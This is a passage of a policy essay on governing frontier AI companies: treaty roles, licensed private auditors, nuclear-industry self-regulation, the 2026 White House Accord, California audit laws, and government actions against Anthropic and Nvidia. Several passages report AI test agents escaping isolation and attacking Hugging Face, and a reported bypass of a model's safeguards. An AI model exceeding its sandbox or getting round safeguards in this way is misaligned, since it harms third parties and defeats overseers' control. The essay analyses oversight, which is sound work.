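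Keeping companies out of the negotiations would not stop them from influencing a treaty. American drug companies had no vote on the biological weapons protocol, but they could still lobby the US government against it. A formal seat would at least make some of the lobbying visible. It might also give companies a right to be consulted that future governments would find hard to take away.

People who take an antimonopoly view of AI think the companies' size is the deeper problem. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in 2024 that a few firms dominate several layers of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to the models themselves. They recommend tools that governments have long used on railways and utilities, such as barring a company from owning businesses at two layers and requiring it to serve all customers on equal terms. They also support public computing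 resources that do not depend on the largest firms.

Chesterman compares AI companies to the banks that governments rescued in 2008 and argues that a firm too big to regulate is too big. He considers China the only country to have successfully broken up its technology companies, citing Alibaba's split into six parts in 2023. That split was less complete than it sounded, because Alibaba cancelled the planned separation of its cloud business within months.

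Breaking up AI developers might make a treaty harder to enforce. Belfield's argument for international rules depends on having few companies to watch, and splitting OpenAI in two could create another competitor. Separating cloud companies from developers would be more useful. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power, and trains competing models. A cloud company with no stake in any developer would have less reason to help a customer hide an illegal training run.

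A treaty signed by today's leading companies could also protect their position. Governments might consult the same five firms for years and design the rules around their methods. Bremmer and Suleyman say that giving the largest companies special treatment need not harm start-ups, but they do not explain how a new company would get a seat.

### How much do the companies' interests conflict with a treaty?

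Tobacco companies cannot prosper if the tobacco convention fully succeeds. Whether AI companies could prosper under a successful treaty depends on what it requires of them. A rule against helping people make nerve agents would cost them as little as the chemical weapons ban cost chemical producers, and their expertise would make the rule easier to apply. A long halt to frontier training would put them in a position much closer to that of tobacco companies.

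Bremmer and Suleyman argue that companies have a reason to support strict rules because uncontrolled AI would be bad for business too. Chesterman is more doubtful. He thinks companies have the power to restrain AI but no interest in limits that reduce their profits, and that the users who would benefit from restraint have little power to impose it.

An example shows how both could be partly right. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion from a new model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society should not want the model released. But the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It would rather avoid the disaster, as Bremmer and Suleyman say, but it would still expect to gain $5 billion by releasing the model.

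For this reason, companies seem poorly placed to vote on how much risk the public should accept. They would be more useful answering technical questions, such as whether a test can be cheated or how long an inspection would interrupt training. Several international bodies have separated knowledge from decision-making power, though Bremmer and Suleyman often treat the two as inseparable.

The International Labour Organization gives business a vote. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its annual conference, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the votes. Employers have a quarter of the votes, so they can block a convention only if one in nine of the other delegates joins them. Workers have an equal share to balance them. An AI treaty that gave companies a vote would need a similar counterweight, and it is not obvious who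 should provide it, because the people at risk include almost everyone.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out many ozone-destroying chemicals, is a more promising model. Its technical panels include experts from companies that make or use the chemicals. These experts advise on which substitutes work and what they cost, and must declare their interests. Governments then vote. Industry still has influence under this arrangement. California's strawberry growers continued to use the pesticide methyl bromide until 2016, more than a decade after the general deadline for developed countries, because the US government kept requesting exemptions for them. But the parties could reduce those exemptions over time, and the growers had no vote to block the reductions.

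The EU used a similar division of labour for its AI Act. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act, and AI companies were among roughly a thousand participants who could comment. When the code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act to sell in Europe, but it has to show its compliance another way.

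## The case for company self-governance under outside audit

Governments could leave most AI rule-making to specialist private bodies and supervise those bodies. Supporters think this approach could keep up with AI better than a treaty, and could work across borders without one.

A private body can pay its staff close to what AI developers pay, and it can rewrite a test in a week because no legislature has to vote on it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) observes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that an expensive capability today may cost a tenth as much in about a year. If governments spent five years negotiating a rule for the leading developers, many smaller companies might have the same capability before the rule took effect.

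Private bodies can also work abroad by contract. A South Korean developer could hire an American auditor without any agreement between the two governments. Ball sees no current path to global AI governance because the United States and China are in conflict over so much else. He expects private organisations to work across borders more easily than governments can. But a government can still keep them out, and Beijing would probably not let an American auditor examine DeepSeek's training runs.

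### A market for private regulators

Ball proposes a law creating a government commission, which would include senior officials and members chosen by Congress and the president. The commission would license private regulators with the necessary expertise and independence from the industry. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that wanted a certificate would pick a regulator, meet its standards and accept an audit every year. A yearly audit seems slow for a product that changes every week, though Ball expects regulators to use AI to monitor developers automatically.

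In return, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers do. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's bank account, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

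This offer would attract some developers more than others. If a company expected to pay $300 million a year in damages for misuse, and meeting the standards cost $50 million, it would save $250 million by joining. A company that expected to pay only $20 million would lose $30 million, so it would probably stay out. The scheme therefore depends on developers expecting lawsuits to cost them more than meeting the standards.

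If a developer broke the rules, its private regulator could withdraw the certificate. If the regulator ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this risk would stop developers from flocking to the most lenient regulator. It might also make the commission reluctant to revoke a licence. If one regulator had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of a failure at one of them.

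The protection would hurt victims like the hospital, which might never find the criminal. Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to govern this kind of harm, since judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI and about half the money goes to lawyers and other costs. He also suggests a compromise in which the full protection would cover only damage below a limit such as $500 million.

Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. That paper also proposes private regulators that compete for business under government licences, but it requires every company in the market to choose one. Ball made joining optional, partly so that his system would be tested against ordinary liability law. The compulsory version suits frontier AI better, because one reckless developer outside the system could do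 as much damage as one inside it.

### How nuclear operators inspected each other

The nuclear power industry has tried something similar since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. That October, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

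About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, interview managers and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives have learned each other's results at an annual meeting, which is embarrassing for those whose plants have the worst grades.

A bad grade also costs money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its American members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and federal law also gives operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator in the country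 has to contribute, and the maximum is more than $150 million per reactor.

Rees's best-known case is Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO's president then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and its two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had a much greater effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

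American reactors became more reliable under this arrangement. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial interest in keeping their plants running. But both bodies missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel.

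After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators extended the idea to the rest of the world. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War, and engineers from East and West began visiting each other's plants. A general treaty on nuclear safety did not take effect until 1996. Governments can adopt treaties quickly when the treaties require little, however, and within five months of Chernobyl they had adopted two narrower ones on warning each other of accidents and helping in emergencies.

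WANO could send review teams abroad, but the NRC could close plants only in the United States. In countries with a weak regulator, operators had less reason to act on a bad review. Japanese utilities belonged to WANO and had their own mutual body, yet a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident found that the regulator had colluded with the industry it was supposed to oversee. WANO responded to Fukushima by reviewing plants more often.

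AI developers might find it harder to inspect each other. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost nothing by showing another company a safer procedure. OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and neither would want the other's engineers watching a training run. Independent auditors would avoid that problem. Ball adds that auditors could pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

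### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is voluntary. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits each company to four layers of control:

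1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
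4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord does not name an auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could therefore pay an auditor to try to make its model attack a bank, while another could ask only for a review of its written procedures.

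The original document had no deadlines, but officials and the companies set some at a meeting on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, although it could meet all of them with a weak audit.

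The signatories disagree about how much more they should do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord added little because every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. The accord may have added little to these broad types of safeguard, but the audits could still improve if the companies agreed on demanding standards.

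### California's laws on auditors

Illinois also has an audit law, SB 315, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The two Californian laws regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on work where a financial or business tie would be likely to impair their independence. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. The auditor gives the company a report, which must include how to fix any deficiencies.

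SB 813 adds a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it can assess AI risks. It must also report to the state every year on its methods, funding and governance, but these reports need not include its findings about particular companies.

The idea is close to Ball's, partly through a direct connection, since Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* names as the source of the bill. But the final law is much weaker than his proposal. In August legislators removed a state commission and the provisions for minimum and advanced safety standards, changes that the software trade association BSA welcomed. A developer also gains less from an audit than under Ball's scheme. If somebody sues it over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in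 GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The same text lets companies pay these auditors at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an auditor who wants to work for the company again still has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in a 2013 paper that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and that the factories cut their pollution. California could use a similar system without employing any auditors itself.

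Newsom is considering stricter measures. On 18 September he ordered officials to bring much of the work forward to 2027 and to advise him by 16 November on whether to place verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and require a "kill switch" for their models, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Evaluators inside the company

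An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and training. A visiting auditor sees what a company has prepared for the visit, but an evaluator who is there every day might notice that staff have switched off a monitoring tool or ignored a worrying test result. Continuing access also suits AI better than an annual audit because a dangerous capability can appear midway through a training run.

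Amodei called for embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies have since agreed to the White House's deadline for hiring external auditors, but a single two-week visit by an auditor can satisfy the accord.

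Nuclear regulation is also a useful model for auditing AI companies. The NRC keeps its own resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The inspectors work for the government, so the plant cannot dismiss them. An outside evaluator who relies on an AI developer's invitation has less protection and may hesitate to report something that could end the arrangement.

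These systems divide up the work and the power quite differently:

| Arrangement | Who audits | Who pays | Who sees the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Member companies | The plant's managers; NRC staff can also read it | A worse grade, higher premiums and pressure from other executives; the NRC can separately close the plant |
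| Ball's framework | A licensed private regulator | Presumably the developer | The regulator; the commission can investigate | Loss of protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an external auditor | The company | A committee of the company's board | The committee should have the problem fixed; no legal penalty |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | Usually the company | The company | Recommended fixes; any penalty for the company must come from another law |
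| Embedded evaluators, as pledged | An outside assessor working inside the company | Depends on the agreement with the company | Depends on the agreement | The company decides, unless a law or contract gives someone else that power |

### Can anyone punish a broken promise?

Under the accord, audit reports go no further than a group of the company's own directors, and no agency can fine the company or stop a release because of what they contain. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that the document imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

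Independent directors may still take an unfavorable audit report seriously, since they can dismiss the chief executive and a disaster could destroy the company. But their legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, so they might release a model whose dangers fell mostly on other people. The release would not break the accord, provided they believed someone had dealt with the auditor's concerns.

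A public promise can have legal force even if the document containing it does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could probably treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible violations of the ban, and lawyers expect it to demand documents and testimony from executives (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Investigators could then obtain audit reports that nobody had sent to the government.

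Facebook, now part of Meta, shows how this can work and how long it can take. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled and agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for 2015 to 2017, although Facebook learned during that time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users. The FTC received the assessments, but journalists made the scandal public in 2018. The next year Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the earlier settlement.

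The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it has to obtain an order and then catch the company violating it. Vague promises are also hard to prove false. A court could easily decide whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust". And deception law would not stop a developer from doing something dangerous that it had announced.

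California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is stronger on this point. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A frontier developer could easily afford that, though a public lawsuit might worry its customers and investors more than the penalty would.

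Another reply is that the accord could be a first draft of a law. Its text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations over time. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, according to the schedule in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By then the companies should have appointed their auditors, so officials could draw on some experience.

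The US nuclear power industry offers a precedent for self-governance under outside oversight. Its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, began overseeing the accreditation of training programmes for plant workers in the 1980s. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made proper training a legal requirement, and it accepts this accreditation as evidence that a plant complies. The industry kept much of the technical work, but the regulator could now act against a company that neglected training.

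AI Central sees a risk of regulatory capture in such a law, because the six signatories would have written the rules and already be following them. Congress could exempt developers below the frontier, but it would also have to change the accord's most important feature, its procedure for handling bad audit reports. The law would have to require auditors to send serious findings to a regulator and give that regulator the power to halt a training run or a release.

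Some of the industry would accept compulsory rules. OpenAI supported both of California's bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BSA opposed the bills even after legislators had made clear that no developer would have to undergo an audit.

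## Do governments still control the AI companies?

A regulator with the power to halt a training run would achieve little if the company ignored the regulator or if nobody told the regulator about the run. Chesterman doubts that governments have the control that most proposals for an AI treaty assume. He accepts that states can still regulate markets, restrict the supply of chips and impose heavy costs on companies. But he argues that their authority "no longer maps neatly" onto the sources of power that matter most, because private firms decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it.

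In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. He accepts that today's companies have less economic and military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The East India Company is an example of a state taking power back. The British Parliament put the company's rule in India under government supervision in 1784, ended most of its trade monopoly in 1813, and took over its territories in 1858. The takeover came after a huge rebellion, which fits Chesterman's view that major changes in the international order require a crisis.

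People who ask whether governments control AI companies may be asking about legal power, knowledge or political will. An official might have the authority to stop a model without knowing it was dangerous, or might know and choose to allow it. Recent cases suggest that governments have a lot of power over what companies sell, know much less than they need to, and are most willing to act when they see a threat to themselves.

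### The order that switched off two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version without a licence, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

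Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both versions for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey but warned that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

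The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's version, in which David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the one attack Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Each side had an interest in its own version, and the public has little independent evidence to judge between them.

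The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn the government about serious misuse. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on releasing future models.

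*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request, without an order, but said that this should not become the long-term default.

The government had removed a leading product from the world market in a few hours and won promises about future models. But its legal case was weak, because export law fairly clearly covers giving a model's weights to a foreigner, while Anthropic's customers only send questions over the internet and get answers, without ever receiving the weights.

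Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules. In 2016 they also said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, while the order covered every foreigner.

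A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so judges may never decide whether it was lawful. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

R Street, an American think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The servers running Anthropic's models were a chokepoint for the June order, because the company could switch off access to the models. The order would have been useless against models whose weights anyone can download, including many Chinese models.

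The order also did much less than a safety treaty would have to. It restricted who could use two finished models, but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Under its terms, Americans could have kept using Fable throughout. Restricting only foreigners makes sense if the main worry is foreign spies and hackers, but it would not help against a system that nobody could control.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

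The Pentagon had already spent months trying to make Anthropic loosen its rules. The Pentagon began using the company's Claude models in March 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. According to the court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

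As the talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. The 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defence. Days later, Hegseth instead declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. On 27 February 2026, President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that governments had previously reserved the supply chain label for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, and the company stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

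Anthropic kept its two restrictions and sued. It filed in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the Pentagon's fears hard to believe, partly because officials were still discussing how they might use Mythos.

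An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably distrust a supplier that builds restrictions into its product, even if the supplier's motives are good. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

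The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and the work its contractors do for it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed in November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

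So far the government has punished Anthropic but has not obtained Claude on the terms the government wanted. This supports Chesterman's argument, because the company decided what its model would do and kept to it under heavy pressure. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, so more government control would not have made AI safer in this case.

The rulings do not mean that courts would block a treaty. Judge Lin objected that officials had retaliated against Anthropic and given it no chance to respond. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a law that applies to every large developer and gives each one notice and a right of appeal.

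### Chips, and a rule that lasted four months

The US government has had more practice at controlling chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing a version with slower connections between chips, which it could legally sell there. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on about 2,000 of these chips.

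The government banned that version a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker one. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence for this chip too, which cost the company $4.5 billion in unsold stock and cancelled orders. They told it in the same kind of private letter that Anthropic later received, which Just Security describes as fairly regular in the chip trade. That August, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

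Nvidia obeyed every rule and kept looking for products the rules allowed. The export controls still had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to go much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited chip sales to most countries and required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Nvidia publicly opposed the rule. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, two days before companies had to start complying.

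Chesterman uses this episode to show that state power is real but contingent. Trump dropped the controls on models but kept those on chips. A year later, his officials wanted to control a model, but they lacked the export category for weights that the Diffusion Rule would have created. That category might not have covered customers who used a model over the internet, but it would have given officials a clearer place to start.

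### The European Commission and Beijing

On paper, the European Union has some of the strongest powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

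The Commission does not appear to have fined an AI developer under these powers yet, which is unsurprising after a few months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it issued its first fine two years after opening the investigation, when it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025. Within weeks, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law, from entering the country. The Commission can expect similar retaliation if it fines OpenAI or Google.

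Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta withheld a new model in 2024 because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. The European Commission can therefore protect its own market, but it has little control over what an American company trains and uses at home.

China has much more control over its companies. In 2020 it stopped Ant Group's stock market listing. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York despite regulators' concerns about data security, and within days regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Its app did not return to the stores until January 2023.

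The closest precedent for a ban on frontier AI training is China's July 2021 order that companies whose main business was tutoring children in school subjects become non-profits. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people and lost most of its stock market value. It survived by offering other courses and selling farm products on livestreams. Some families hired private tutors illegally, often at higher prices, but the large companies obeyed.

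Beijing could probably enforce a limit on DeepSeek or Alibaba just as quickly. But other countries would have to trust the Chinese government not to secretly let a company break the limit, because no independent Chinese court or newspaper would be likely to expose it. China also began to ease its campaign against technology companies in 2022, when its economy was slowing. That suggests it might struggle to maintain a long halt to AI development if the halt became expensive.

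### What governments find out, and when

In the June case, officials learned of the problem from another company. American and British government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, but a report by Amazon's researchers led to the order. If Amazon had kept quiet to protect its investment, the government might have done nothing.

The attack on Hugging Face the next month shows that even the developer may not know what its own systems are doing. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computers. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

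A duty to report incidents would not have helped the government during that week, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. An inspector with access to the company's logs might have noticed it sooner, because there was a lot of activity to see. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files.

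Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the breach in August, but the Australian government did not receive a report until September. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, but a foreign AI developer that learns of a breach of somebody else's records may have no such duty.

A treaty that worked only through companies' home governments might not have been much faster. OpenAI would have reported to the US government, which would then have had to decide what to tell the Australian government. A rule requiring developers to warn the victim directly would be simpler and would not depend on relations between the two governments.

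Some governments have chosen to collect less information about AI companies than they could. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, but Trump revoked it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other partners (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*), but companies can refuse.

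California's SB 53 does require developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so in the Medicare case a similar rule could have shortened the delay between August and September but not the one between June and August.

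A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations in training. The Commission can then ask questions before release. Officials learn how large the model is, but they would still need the company's help to find out what it can do.

### What each kind of treaty would ask of governments

A nuclear-style treaty that limited training would need a new American law. The government found ways to restrict Anthropic's sales and blacklist its products, but no existing statute clearly lets an agency stop a training run because it is dangerous. If Congress passed such a law, large developers would probably obey it. Anthropic switched off its newest product within hours of an order it considered wrong, and fought the Pentagon in court without defying any judge. A company with staff, offices and bank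 accounts in California has few ways to openly resist the US government.

Governments also need less help from companies to check the size of training runs than to check how models behave. Inspectors could check the size of a run from chip counts and power records, without relying on a developer's opinion of its own model. But to enforce a rule against agents that break into other people's computers, governments would need test results and logs from inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. That would require embedded evaluators, or something similar, with a duty to report to the government. The White House Accord's auditors would not meet this need, because they report to the company's own board.

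A climate-style agreement would be easier to start, because each government could use the powers it already has. The Commission could enforce the AI Act, California could collect its incident reports, and Beijing could instruct its companies. But governments would rely mainly on company reports, which are harder to trust for AI than for power plant emissions. OpenAI could not have given anyone an accurate account of its agents' behaviour in the week after the July attack.

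National pledges would also depend more on political will, which has changed quickly. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. The United States reversed its ban on one of Nvidia's chips within months, in return for part of the revenue. If each country could set and revise its own limit on AI, a new president or a slow economy might be enough to loosen it. A binding treaty with a long notice period would make this harder, though the United States has withdrawn from the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement.

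None of the cases shows a government accepting serious harm to its own AI industry to protect people in other countries. Washington acted in June because it feared that foreigners would misuse an American model, and Beijing acted against Didi partly to protect Chinese data. Their new dialogue on AI does not yet require either government to do more. Negotiators might therefore make more progress by starting with dangers that both governments already see as threats to themselves, such as attacks on their networks by AI agents. A limit on training would require both governments to see the most capable models, including those made by their own companies, as threats to themselves too.

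## Will companies restrain themselves, alone or together?

If the American and Chinese governments are slow to limit their own AI companies, the companies could limit themselves. So far they have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep. They have also paused expensive work that no law required them to pause, and one has withdrawn the promise that was hardest to keep. Restraint would probably go further if rivals agreed on it, but antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, prices or innovation.

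### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a summit on AI in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

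Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would describe how the company tested its models and define the thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. In the boldest promise, each company said it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could keep this promise by choosing lenient ones.

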